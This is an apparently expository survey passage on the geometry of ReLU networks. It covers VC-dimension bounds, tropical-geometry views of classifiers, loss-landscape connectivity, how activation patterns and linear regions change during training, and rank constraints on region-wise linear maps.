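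*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) extends the lower bound to Transformers. If all tokens but one stay fixed, a suitable Transformer acts on the remaining token as a ReLU network with about the same numbers of layers and parameters, so Transformers can shatter as many points as such ReLU networks.

These networks are as delicate as the sawtooth. In the example with ten digits, changing a stored weight by $\tfrac1{1024}$ flips a label, and the layers that extract the digits contain weights of 4,096. The VC dimension depends on which labelings some choice of parameters can produce, whether or not training could find those parameters.

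### Exponentially many pieces, far fewer free labels

Depth can raise the bound on the number of labelings while leaving the number of input regions about the same. With two inputs, one hidden layer of 96 neurons typically gives about as many input regions as three hidden layers of 32. But $S$ is 673 for the single layer and 5,697 for the three layers, and the bound on the VC dimension rises from about 8,900 to about 82,000. Because these are upper bounds, they allow the deeper network to shatter more points but don't prove that it can.

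For the sawtooth network, by contrast, the number of linear pieces far exceeds the VC dimension. Twenty layers of two neurons can produce 1,048,576 linear pieces on a line, but this architecture has only 121 parameters and a VC dimension of at most about 21,100. If we put one data point in each of 22,000 different pieces, there is some labeling of those points that no choice of parameters can produce.

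The digit construction is closely related to the sawtooth, because to read the last of $m$ binary digits, a network has to alternate between two outputs as its input runs through $2^m$ consecutive numbers. This takes about $2^m$ linear pieces, which Bartlett and colleagues use to prove that $m$ can be at most of order $L\log(W/L)$. For example, a thousand pieces are enough to read about ten digits. Each digit is one freely chosen label, so about $2^m$ pieces add only about $m$ labels per stored weight.

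Yang and Yang (2026) point out in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* that the VC dimension also sets a weak requirement, since a network has to shatter only one set of a given size. If an architecture must shatter every set of $N$ distinct points, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to $N$, a result they credit to Eduardo Sontag.

Datasets whose points keep a minimum distance from each other fall between these extremes. If this distance shrinks no faster than a power of $N$ and the input dimension stays fixed, about $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yang and Yang show that such networks can trade width against depth as long as the square of their product is of order $N\log N$. But if the points can be exponentially close together, order $N$ parameters are needed again, even with only two labels.

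### Dividing parameters by labels and by the shape of the boundary

Bounding the number of labelings doesn't reveal how the settings that produce a given labeling fit together. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, study this for classifiers of the form

$$g(x)-h(x),$$

where $g$ is the largest of $n$ linear functions and $h$ is the largest of $m$ others. A point gets the label $+$ if the difference is positive. The function $2|x|-1$ from the three-point classifier is an example, with $g(x)=\max(2x,-2x)$ and $h(x)=1$.

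Every function that a ReLU network computes has this form, but it may need very many linear functions. For ten neurons in one hidden layer, the general construction uses up to 2,048 in $g$ and 1,024 in $h$. The parameters are now the coefficients of these linear functions, not the weights of a network. A given ReLU architecture corresponds to only part of this parameter space, and polynomial inequalities describe that part.

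Brandenburg and colleagues divide the parameter space in two ways. The first division depends on the data. At a fixed data point, comparing the values of two of the linear functions gives a linear inequality in their coefficients with no constant term, so its boundary is a hyperplane through the origin. If we record which of the $n+m$ functions is largest at each data point, all parameter settings with the same record form a convex cone. These cones fit together along their faces to form a collection called a fan.

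Each function in $g$ gets a plus and each function in $h$ gets a minus. A data point's label is the mark of the function that is largest there, so every cone has a single labeling, though several cones may share it. Brandenburg and colleagues call the collection of labeled cones the classification fan. With one function in $g$ and one in $h$, it reduces to the regions of a linear classifier. With $N$ functions and $M$ data points, the fan has at most $N^M$ full-dimensional cones. It reaches this number only if no data point lies in the flat space through the others, so a dataset in the plane can reach it with at most three points.

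The second division does not depend on the data. It groups parameter settings by the combinatorial shape of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where $g(x)=h(x)$. This shape describes which flat pieces the boundary has and how they meet, but not their exact positions.

With one input, two functions in $g$ and one in $h$, there are six parameters and the boundary has at most two points. It has exactly two if the slope of $h$ lies strictly between the slopes of $g$ and $h$ is above $g$ at the kink of $g$. This condition contains products of two parameters, so the borders between parameter sets with different shapes can curve, unlike the walls of the classification fan. With more inputs and more functions, the sets of parameters with a given shape can become arbitrarily complicated.

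Neither of the two divisions refines the other. Take $g(x)=\max(2x,-2x)$, a constant $h(x)=c$, and data points at $-1$ and $1$. Lowering $c$ from 3 to 1 switches both labels from $-$ to $+$, while the boundary still consists of two points, $\pm c/2$. Lowering $c$ further, from 1 to $-1$, makes the boundary disappear, but both labels stay $+$.

### Parameter sets with at most $k$ errors

For a given labeling of the data, the 0/1 loss is the number of points a classifier gets wrong. If some hyperplane separates the data, the parameter settings of a linear classifier that make at most $k$ errors form a connected set for every $k$.

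To see why, we move in a straight line from any setting with at most $k$ errors to one with none. The output at each data point is linear in the parameters, so it changes sign at most once. Points that are correct at the start are also correct at the end, so they stay correct throughout, while points that are wrong at the start become correct and stay so. The number of errors therefore never rises.

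This argument requires that some classifier labels every data point correctly. Otherwise, the set of parameters with the fewest errors can be disconnected, even for linear classifiers. Neighbouring regions differ in the label of one data point, so their error counts differ by one. Two regions with the minimum number of errors therefore can't be neighbours. For the XOR labels on the corners of a square, the linear classifiers with the fewest errors form four separate regions, and each classifier mislabels one point.

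A path between two such regions may have to pass through parameter settings that make many more errors. Brandenburg and colleagues give a family of examples with points on a line. In one, there are 100 evenly spaced points, with the first 25 and last 25 labeled $+$ and the middle 50 labeled $-$. The two best regions make 25 errors each, one misclassifying only the last 25 points and the other only the first 25. Any path between them through neighbouring regions passes through a setting that gives all points the same label and therefore makes 50 errors.

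For piecewise linear classifiers, the sets can be disconnected even when a perfect classifier exists. The simplest example of Brandenburg and colleagues has the data points $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ with labels $+,-,-,+$, and two linear functions in each of $g$ and $h$. One function in $g$ must be largest at the first point and the other at the last, which gives two possibilities. Either function in $h$ can be largest at each of the middle points, which gives four. There are therefore $2 \cdot 4 = 8$ cones of perfect classifiers.

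The eight cones form two disconnected groups of four, one for each assignment in $g$. Moving from one group to the other requires the two functions in $g$ to exchange places. At some moment, one of them would be the larger at both outer points, making $g$ linear between those points. Since $h$ is convex, it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at the outer points. If $g$ is above $h$ at both outer points, it is therefore also above $h$ at the two middle points, which get the wrong label.

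This separation is harmless in itself because both groups contain the same classifiers. Swapping the two functions in $g$ turns one group into the other without changing the classifier.

A second example consists of nine points in the plane in general position, again with two functions in each of $g$ and $h$. Brandenburg and colleagues computed all cones with at most two errors. Sixteen cones classify every point correctly, and they form eight disconnected groups. Another 304 cones make exactly one error and form 28 groups. One of these groups, with 20 cones, borders no cone that classifies every point correctly. Every path from this group to a perfect classifier passes through settings with at least two errors, so the group is a bad local minimum of the 0/1 loss.

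### From error counts to smooth losses

The number of errors is constant within each cone, so the gradient of the 0/1 loss there is zero and gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Training uses a smooth loss instead, such as the logistic loss.

The nine-point example does constrain such training, because parameters that start in the trapped group and move continuously can't reach a perfect classifier without making at least two errors on the way. A smooth loss can still fall while the number of errors rises, because it depends on how wrong each output is. If one point has a margin of $-5$ and another a margin of 1, their combined logistic loss is about 5.3. If both margins become $-0.1$, the number of errors rises from one to two, but the loss falls to about 1.5. So the trap need not be a local minimum of the logistic loss. Training an actual network also allows different paths, because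 it changes the weights rather than the coefficients of $g$ and $h$.

Even for a linear classifier, the two losses can have very different minima. For the 100 points on a line, the 0/1 loss has two separate minima with a high barrier between them. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex, so it has no bad local minima. Its minimum here is at $w=0$ and $b=0$, because the two classes have equal size and the same average position. Gradient descent with small steps therefore converges to a classifier that outputs zero everywhere, although two parameter regions give only 25 errors.

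Brandenburg and Jochemko (2025), in *How to Learn a Star*, obtain a similarly well-behaved smooth loss for some piecewise linear classifiers by fixing the partition of input space in advance. The partition consists of cones that meet at the origin, and each function they use is linear on each cone. The function's only parameters are its values at one fixed point on each edge of the cones, so its output at any data point is linear in the parameters, as it is for a linear classifier.

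If the data are separable by such a function, the settings with at most $k$ errors are again connected. If not, the settings with the fewest errors can be disconnected. In one of their examples, eight points lie on a line, and four separate regions attain the minimum of four errors. They also define a smooth loss, based on an exponential probability model, and prove that it is convex for any labels, so every local minimum is global.

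The tradeoff is lower expressivity, since the VC dimension equals the number of edges. Brandenburg and Jochemko also consider a version in which both the common corner of the cones and the values on the edges can vary. The outputs are then no longer linear in all the parameters, and the sets of parameters with at most $k$ errors can be disconnected even in the interior of parameter space.

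## What changes in each space during training

How often an activation pattern changes during training depends on the parameters' distance from the nearest boundary in parameter space. This distance differs from a data point's distance from the nearest boundary in input space.

### Two distances to the same boundary

Take a neuron in the first layer and write its pre-activation as $z=w\cdot x-b$. (The minus sign only reverses the sign of the bias.) The distance from a point to a hyperplane is the absolute value of the linear function that defines it, divided by the length of that function's gradient. If we fix the parameters, $z$ is a linear function of $x$ with gradient $w$. If we fix $x$, it is a linear function of $(w,b)$ with gradient $(x,-1)$. So the distances are

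$$d_{\text{input}}=\frac{|w\cdot x-b|}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad d_{\text{parameter}}=\frac{|w\cdot x-b|}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+1}}.$$

The first is how far the data point would have to move for the neuron to switch, and the second is how far the parameters would have to move.

For $w=(3,4)$, $b=-1$ and $x=(1,0)$, the pre-activation is 2. The distance to the neuron's boundary is $2/5=0.4$ in input space and $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$ in parameter space. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 10 doesn't move the boundary in input space, so the distance there is still 0.4, but the distance in parameter space increases to about 14.1.

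A neuron with large weights is therefore harder to flip. Suppose each training step changes $(w,b)$ by a vector of length 2. One step in the right direction is enough to flip the original neuron at $x$, but the enlarged neuron needs at least eight. The same step also moves the enlarged neuron's boundary less in input space. A change of length 1 perpendicular to $w$ turns the boundary by about $11^\circ$ when $\lVert w\rVert=5$, and by about $1^\circ$ when $\lVert w\rVert=50$.

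As the weights grow, activation patterns should change less often unless the steps grow too. There are exceptions because the parameter distance depends on the pre-activation, not on the weights alone. In the three-point classifier, $|w|$ grows without limit, but the neurons keep switching at the middle data point because the parameter distance there is $|b|$, which stays close to zero.

But when the weights are small, a small step can turn the boundary by a large angle. If $\lVert w\rVert=0.05$, a change of length 0.05 perpendicular to $w$ turns it by $45^\circ$. Such changes can come from noise, since each step usually computes the gradient on a small random batch of the data. *Neural Characteristic Activation Analysis and Geometric Parameterization for ReLU Networks* (2023) shows that this noise can make the input boundaries unstable, which slows training and worsens predictions on new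 data. It proposes a different parametrisation of the neuron, under which the boundaries move more steadily.

The formula for the parameter distance also holds for a neuron in a later layer if $x$ stands for the previous layer's outputs and only that neuron's parameters change. If the parameters of earlier layers change too, a smaller total change may be enough to switch the neuron on or off.

### Flips and weight updates in 18 training runs

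In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) propose that activation patterns settle before the weights do. They first prove that, for almost every choice of parameters and almost every input, a sufficiently small parameter change leaves the input's pattern unchanged. This is because a network has finitely many neurons, so if none is exactly at its boundary, the parameters can move some positive distance before any neuron switches on or off. The theorem doesn't establish whether actual training steps are that small.

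To find out, they recorded two quantities after every batch in 18 combinations of a network and a dataset. One was the average absolute change of a parameter since the previous batch. The other was the share of neurons that had flipped on a fixed sample $S$ of validation inputs, which are inputs held out from training:

$$\Delta a=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\text{number of flips in layer }\ell}{|S|\,n_\ell},$$

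where $L$ is the number of layers they recorded and $n_\ell$ is the width of layer $\ell$. If 20 flips occur in a layer of 100 neurons on ten inputs, that layer's share is 2%.

Each run gives two curves, one for the weight updates and one for the flips. Pérez-Corral and colleagues smoothed both, rescaled each to run from about 0 to 1, and calculated its average height. Their main result is the average height of the weight curve divided by that of the flip curve. A ratio above 1 means the flips were near their maximum for less of the run than the weight updates were.

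| Type of network | Combinations | Range of ratios | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.71–1.23 | 1.02 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 1.12–3.6 | 2.5 |
| Transformer | 7 | 1.7–12 | 6.8 |

The ratio averaged 3.85 over all 18 cases and was above 1 in all but one. The exception was a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with a ratio of 0.71. Pérez-Corral and colleagues attribute this low ratio to large fluctuations in the number of flips during the first batches. In the Transformers, they recorded only the feed-forward blocks, which they had given ReLU activations. The fully connected networks, which are closest to those in the theorems, show almost no difference between flips and weight updates.

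The two curves are scaled separately, so a ratio of 3.85 doesn't mean that the patterns settled 3.85 times sooner. Suppose 10% of neurons flip at every batch during the first twentieth of a run, and 1% after that. The rescaled curve is 1 at first and then 0, with an average height of 0.05, even though neurons keep flipping throughout the run. Pérez-Corral and colleagues caution that the heights describe relative cumulative change, not the time of settling.

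The optimiser may explain part of the large ratios too. All seven Transformers used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that keeps its steps about equally large even when the gradient shrinks, and no schedule reduced the learning rate. The language model GPT-2 had the highest ratio, with an average height of 0.97 for the weight curve and 0.08 for the flip curve. The weight updates in this run hardly declined, so almost any decline in the flips would have given a high ratio.

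In MNIST experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found that the activation patterns of some images were still changing near the end of training. The successful runs had already fitted the data by then, so they were moving between parameter regions that all contain a perfect classifier. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) divides a training run into phases according to its activation patterns. Many patterns change rapidly in the first phase. The network then becomes simpler as one group of neuron states turns from on to off, and later more complicated again as another group turns from off to on. The other states stay the same.

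### Lazy training

Very wide networks can fit their data with hardly any flips. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the parameters follow nearly the same path as they would if the network were replaced by its linear approximation around the initial parameters $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

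This function is linear in $\theta$ but generally not in $x$. In a ReLU network, the approximation can be accurate only if few activation patterns change, because the Jacobian jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off.

The parameter distance shows why width can have this effect. Consider

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x-b_i),\qquad a_i=\pm1,$$

and draw every weight and bias in the hidden layer from a standard normal distribution. For any data point, each neuron's parameter distance is then the absolute value of a standard normal variable, whatever the width.

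However, each neuron needs to move less in a wider network. If each of the $m$ neurons changes by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by about $m\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}=1$. With 10,000 neurons, each moves by only about 0.01, and only 0.8% of them start within that distance of the parameter boundary of a given data point. With a million neurons, each moves by about 0.001, and the share that start within that distance falls to 0.08%. The number of neurons that might flip rises from about 80 to about 800, but they become a negligible share of the network.

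Width alone doesn't make training lazy. If we replace the factor $1/\sqrt m$ by $1/m$, each neuron has to move by an amount of order 1 to change the output by 1, and the patterns can change at any width. Chizat and colleagues conclude that laziness comes from the scale of the model. Small networks can also be lazy if we multiply the output by a large enough factor and keep the initial output near zero. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also stresses that infinitely wide networks need not be lazy, and that those that aren't can perform better.

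Large initial weights have the same effect as a large output factor. Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases, and multiply the weights of both layers by 10. The parameter distances of the hidden neurons become ten times larger. The output also becomes ten times more sensitive to changes in the hidden weights, so these weights need to move only a tenth as far. Relative to the distance to a flip, the necessary movement is 100 times smaller. (The initial output must stay small for this to work. Chizat and colleagues achieve this by starting with pairs of identical neurons whose output weights have opposite signs.)

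They tested how lazy training affects accuracy in practice with VGG-11, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the network's output by factors from 1 to 10 million and measured activation stability, the share of neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training. As the factor grew, accuracy dropped sharply and then levelled off, as one would expect if the network was approaching its linear approximation. They also trained widened versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, another image network. Activation stability averaged 100% in the lazy versions.

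| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Two older methods that fit a linear function of fixed features reached 82% and 84% accuracy on the test images, much better than the lazy networks. The lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, despite having far more parameters than images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to poor conditioning, the same problem that slows training when the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel matrix is tiny.

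Sufficiently wide networks with standard initialisation become lazy, but the networks that perform well in practice are reportedly far from this limit. The theorems about lazy training are therefore a poor guide to how activation patterns change in the networks that perform well.

### Patterns that settle after one step

Activation patterns can also settle early in networks that aren't lazy. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* for a single neuron trained with squared error on data with very many input dimensions. Many patterns change in the first step, and none change after it.

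The reason is easiest to see for data points of length 1 at right angles to each other. Let $p_j=w\cdot x_j$ be the neuron's pre-activation on data point $j$, with label $y_j$. A gradient step changes $w$ by a combination of the data points where the neuron is on. Since the points are at right angles, each of them affects only its own pre-activation:

$$p_j\leftarrow\begin{cases}p_j-\eta\,(p_j-y_j)&\text{if } p_j>0,\\ p_j&\text{if } p_j\le0.\end{cases}$$

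Training starts with $p_j=0.01$ on every data point and uses a step size of $\eta=\tfrac12$. If a point's label is 1, its pre-activation goes to 0.505, then to about 0.75, and continues towards 1. If the label is $-1$, the first step takes the pre-activation to $-0.495$. The neuron is then off at that data point, so the point no longer influences the weights, and its pre-activation never changes again.

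High-dimensional random points are only nearly at right angles, so each point slightly affects the others. Lai and colleagues prove that these effects are too weak to cause further flips if the number of dimensions is large enough. When the data vary equally in all directions and the labels have similar sizes, a constant times $n^2$ dimensions is enough for $n$ data points. After the first step, training is then ordinary linear regression on the points with positive labels. The neuron fits these points exactly and outputs zero on the rest, which is the best a single neuron with a positive output weight can do.

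The final weights are close to the shortest weight vector with the same outputs, but differ from it if some labels are negative. In the example with right angles, the shortest vector has a pre-activation of exactly 0 on the point labelled $-1$, while gradient descent leaves it at $-0.495$.

The theorem requires small initial weights that make the neuron active on every data point. Random weights rarely meet this condition. If ten nearly perpendicular points have positive labels, a random neuron is active on all ten only about once in 1,024 draws. In the simulations of Lai and colleagues, when the neuron started out inactive on a positively labelled point, it stayed inactive there, and training ended in a bad local minimum. A pattern that settles early is therefore not a good sign in itself, since it can be the wrong one.

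A second theorem covers two neurons, one whose output is added and one whose output is subtracted. The first fits the positive labels and the second fits the negative ones, so together they fit all the data. For more neurons, Lai and colleagues have results only for a special initialization in which different groups of neurons are active on different data points. Their simulations show more complicated interactions when the dimension only moderately exceeds the number of data points, and they have no theorem for that case.

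### Measuring the density of boundaries near the data

Hanin and Rolnick found that the total number of regions in input space changes little during training, but the regions can move. Following this movement requires knowing how many boundaries lie near the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) defines a measure of this called local complexity.

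They add a little independent normal noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every bias. This blurs the boundaries, so that one can speak of their density at a single point $x$. The density is the average size of the boundaries inside a small ball around $x$, divided by the volume of the ball, as the ball shrinks to a point. With two inputs, for example, this is a length per unit area. The local complexity is the average of this density over the data distribution. It is approximately

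$$\text{LC}\approx\sum_{\text{neurons } i}\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert\nabla z_i(x)\rVert\;\varphi_\sigma(z_i(x))\,\big],$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise, and the average is over both the noise and the data. A neuron counts at $x$ only if a path of active neurons connects it to the output. The formula resembles Hanin and Rolnick's formula for the average number of switches, but it applies to one particular network with slightly perturbed biases instead of to random networks.

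For the neuron with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=1$, noise with $\sigma=1$ gives a density of $5\,\varphi_1(2)\approx0.27$ at the point $(1,0)$. If we multiply $w$ and $b$ by 10 and keep the noise the same, the density there is practically zero, although the boundary hasn't moved. The noise shifts the boundary only a tenth as far, so it almost never comes near the point. With a fixed $\sigma$, the local complexity therefore depends on the size of the weights as well as on where the boundaries are.

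Patel and Montúfar relate the local complexity to the dimension of a network's features, which are the pre-activations of its hidden layers. Near a typical input, only some directions of change affect a layer's features. The number of these directions is the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input, and they call its average over the data the local rank. They prove that low local ranks imply a low local complexity, as long as no neuron is too steep. Each row of the matrix is one neuron's gradient, so the gradients can't all be large when there are few independent directions and the steepness is limited. A bound in the other direction also holds for a version of the rank that ignores very small effects.

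Another theorem shows that low local complexity implies low total variation, unless the later layers greatly amplify small changes. Total variation is the average steepness $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert$ of the network's output over the data.

A low total variation can rule out adversarial examples near a data point. Suppose a network with one input has an output above $\gamma>0$ at a data point, and the data have a density of at least $c$ everywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. To change the classification within that distance, the output has to fall by more than $\gamma$, which would contribute more than $c\gamma$ to the total variation. So if the total variation is at most $c\gamma$, there are no adversarial examples within $\varepsilon$ of the data point. Patel and Montúfar prove this only for a single input, but they note that small gradients also hinder the usual gradient-based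 search for adversarial examples when there are more inputs.

One experiment tested the connection on a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, local complexity and total variation dropped while the network became more robust to adversarial examples. In a second experiment, a network learned a map between two sets of normally distributed variables, and its local complexity and local rank fell together.

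On other datasets the quantities didn't always move together, partly because the theorem on total variation depends on the steepness of the later layers, which also changes during training. Patel and Montúfar suggest that weight decay is one cause of the late drop, because they can bound the local complexity by a power of the size of the weights. Networks they trained with more weight decay typically had lower local complexity. They also show that, for networks with one hidden layer, the local complexity hardly changes while the parameters stay close to their initial values, as in lazy training. How it evolves during ordinary training is still an open problem.

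### Boundaries gather near the data and then leave

The late drop first appeared in experiments by Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024). Their paper, *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, studies grokking, in which a network starts to predict new data well long after it has fitted its training data. Around each data point they place 50 probe points, usually at a distance of 0.005, in pairs on opposite sides along 25 random perpendicular directions. Their simpler version of local complexity is the number of neurons that are on at some probes and off at others, since the boundary of such a neuron must pass between the probes. For later layers the count is approximate, because the earlier layers distort the neighbourhood.

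The count typically went through three phases:

1. It fell soon after initialisation.
2. It rose, usually until the network had fitted the training data. During this phase, it was sometimes higher around training points than around test points.
3. It fell again, often long after the test accuracy had levelled off.

The first two phases match Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the mean distance to the nearest boundary grew quickly at first and then slowly shrank. They trained for only 20 epochs and saw no second fall in density.

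In a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the last phase began after about 10,000 steps. The density of region boundaries also fell around random points, so Humayun and colleagues computed the exact input regions on a plane through three training images to find where the boundaries had moved. The region boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary. The training images were now in large regions, far from the steepest parts of the function.

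The network also began to resist adversarial examples at about the time the density began its final fall. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it began after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps the accuracy on adversarial examples was almost as high as on ordinary test images. Wider and deeper networks went through the final phase earlier. It came later when the networks had more random labels to memorise.

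Not all networks behave like this, despite the paper's title. When Humayun and colleagues started training with weights eight times their usual size, the first fall in density did not occur. Batch normalisation, which rescales pre-activations using the statistics of each batch, had a greater effect. It keeps the boundaries close to the data, and in their convolutional networks it prevented or greatly delayed the gain in robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, the density kept rising and training never entered the last phase.

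It makes sense for boundaries to gather where the classification changes, since the function has to bend most there. But Humayun and colleagues don't know why they gather so late in training.

More recently, Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted boundaries separately within and between classes. They trained networks to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements. They then drew straight segments between pairs of held-out cases and counted how many times neurons switched along each, before and after training. As a control, they used segments between random points unrelated to the data.

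A formula for the average number of switches at initialisation lets us check whether the starting point was typical. For two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it predicted 47.1 switches between two malignant cases and 71.0 between a malignant and a benign one. The measured averages were 46.5 and 70.6.

Training reduced the count between cases of the same class by 24.1% for malignant and 22.5% for benign tumours. Between the classes, it increased by 18.6%. The control changed by only $-4.3\%$, so the main effect was a redistribution of the boundaries. In a network with three hidden layers, the changes were largest in the last one:

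| Segment between | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | $-7.7\%$ | $-27.1\%$ | $-48.5\%$ | $-27.3\%$ |
| Two benign cases | $-7.6\%$ | $-26.1\%$ | $-45.1\%$ | $-25.9\%$ |
| A malignant and a benign case | $+7.6\%$ | $+10.1\%$ | $+30.5\%$ | $+15.5\%$ |
| Two random points | $0.0\%$ | $-10.4\%$ | $-17.7\%$ | $-9.2\%$ |

These are averages over 50 combinations of data split and initialisation, and the changes within and between classes had the same direction in all 50. But all the splits come from one dataset of 569 cases. Özkan and Hirsch also don't claim that their formula holds for trained weights.

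### Training without labels

If boundaries gather between classes because fitting the labels requires it, training without labels might produce fewer of them. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares the two kinds of training. A self-supervised network learns features from unlabelled images, typically by giving similar outputs to two altered versions of the same image. Contrastive methods, unlike self-distillation methods, also push the outputs for different images apart.

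Muthivhi and van Zyl used the same main architecture for all networks on a given dataset. After 100 epochs of training, they counted the linear regions on a plane through three images from different classes.

| Method | Type | MNIST: regions | MNIST: accuracy | FashionMNIST: regions | FashionMNIST: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labels | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| SupCon | Labels | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
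| Triplet loss | Labels | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| MoCo | Contrastive | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| BYOL | Self-distillation | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |
| SimSiam | Self-distillation | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |

Most of the self-supervised networks had far fewer regions than the networks trained with labels, but they were also less accurate. The gap is smaller at equal accuracy. When SupCon reached SimCLR's final accuracy on MNIST, it had about 7,200 regions, which is 1.7 times as many as SimCLR, compared with 2.6 times without matching accuracy. MoCo doesn't fit the pattern well, since it had more regions on MNIST than the triplet-loss network, which used labels.

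The final counts are more reliable than the account of how they changed during training, because the main text and a figure caption conflict on the supervised networks. The text describes a rapid rise followed by a slight decrease, while the caption puts the decrease first. In both, the self-supervised counts fell soon after the start and then grew slowly or levelled off.

Counting regions may also help detect collapse early, when a self-supervised network starts to give every image nearly the same output. Muthivhi and van Zyl caused collapse by removing a part of SimSiam that normally prevents it. After about 150 steps, 5% of the initial regions remained. The spread of the network's outputs, which is the usual indicator, didn't begin falling until about step 400.

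### Density can change without a flip

A neuron switches on or off for a data point only when its boundary in input space crosses that point, but the density of boundaries near the data can change before any crossing.

Suppose the data points are 0 and 1 and ten neurons have their kinks between them, at $0.05, 0.15, \dots, 0.95$. If training moves all ten kinks to positions between 0.4 and 0.6, none crosses a data point, so the parameters stay in the same region throughout. But the number of kinks within 0.2 of a data point falls from four to zero. If the decision boundary is at 0.5, this is a small version of the migration that Humayun and colleagues observed.

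A neuron can also flip at a data point without changing the number of kinks within 0.2 of it. This happens, for example, when the neuron's kink moves from 0.01 to the left of the point to 0.01 to its right.

Activation patterns could settle early, as Pérez-Corral and colleagues propose, while the density near the data continues to change for a long time. A boundary can leave the neighbourhoods that Humayun and colleagues usually probe by moving at most 0.005 away from the data point, without passing the point and flipping an activation there. Neither group measured flips and density in the same run, so we don't know how much of the late migration happens without flips.

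The joint activation pattern limits how much the boundaries can rearrange. Along a straight segment between two data points, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is linear, so the neuron switches once if its states at the two ends differ and otherwise not at all. The number of first-layer switches between two data points therefore can't change unless training flips a neuron's state at one of them. In the networks of Özkan and Hirsch, the 7.7% drop in the first layer between malignant cases must have involved such flips.

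Neurons in later layers can switch several times along a segment. A neuron switches an odd number of times if its states at the two ends differ and an even number if they agree, so the patterns at the ends give only the minimum number of switches. Training can remove switches in pairs without flipping any neuron's state at the data points, and some of the 48.5% drop in the third layer may have happened this way.

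## How input regions constrain one another and identify the parameters

The linear functions that a ReLU network computes on thousands of input regions can't all vary independently. A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of 96 neurons and one output typically has 4,657 regions. Each region's linear function has three coefficients, which makes 13,971 in total, but the network has only 385 parameters. The linear functions must therefore satisfy equations that hold for every choice of parameters. Because these functions depend so tightly on the parameters, one can often recover the parameters from the functions.

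### Four linear maps from one set of weights

The simplest example of Alexandr and Montúfar has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. Suppose the weights are

$$W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each hidden neuron has a row of incoming weights in $W^{(1)}$ and a column of outgoing weights in $W^{(2)}$. If only one neuron is on, the network multiplies the input by that neuron's column times its row. If both are on, the two products add up. Writing $M_{10}$ for the map when only the first neuron is on, and so on, we get

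$$M_{10}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&6\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{01}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{11}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{00}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ have rank 1, so the outputs from each region lie on a line through the origin. For example, the data points $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$ are both in the region where only the first neuron is on, and their outputs, $(2,6)$ and $(5,15)$, are multiples of $(1,3)$. Other weights would change the line, but the two outputs would still be multiples of a common vector.

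The four matrices have 16 entries in total, but only six can vary independently. $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ determine the other two matrices, and each has three degrees of freedom because it is a $2\times2$ matrix of rank 1.

In a deeper network, the linear map on a region is the product of all the weight matrices after we delete the neurons that are off. Its rank is at most the smallest number of active neurons in any hidden layer. For example, if a network has ten inputs and ten outputs, and some layer has only two active neurons on a region, the map there has rank at most 2. Such matrices have 36 degrees of freedom instead of 100. With a single output, this limit restricts the map only when some layer has no active neurons, since a matrix with one row never has a rank above 1.

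### Crossing a boundary

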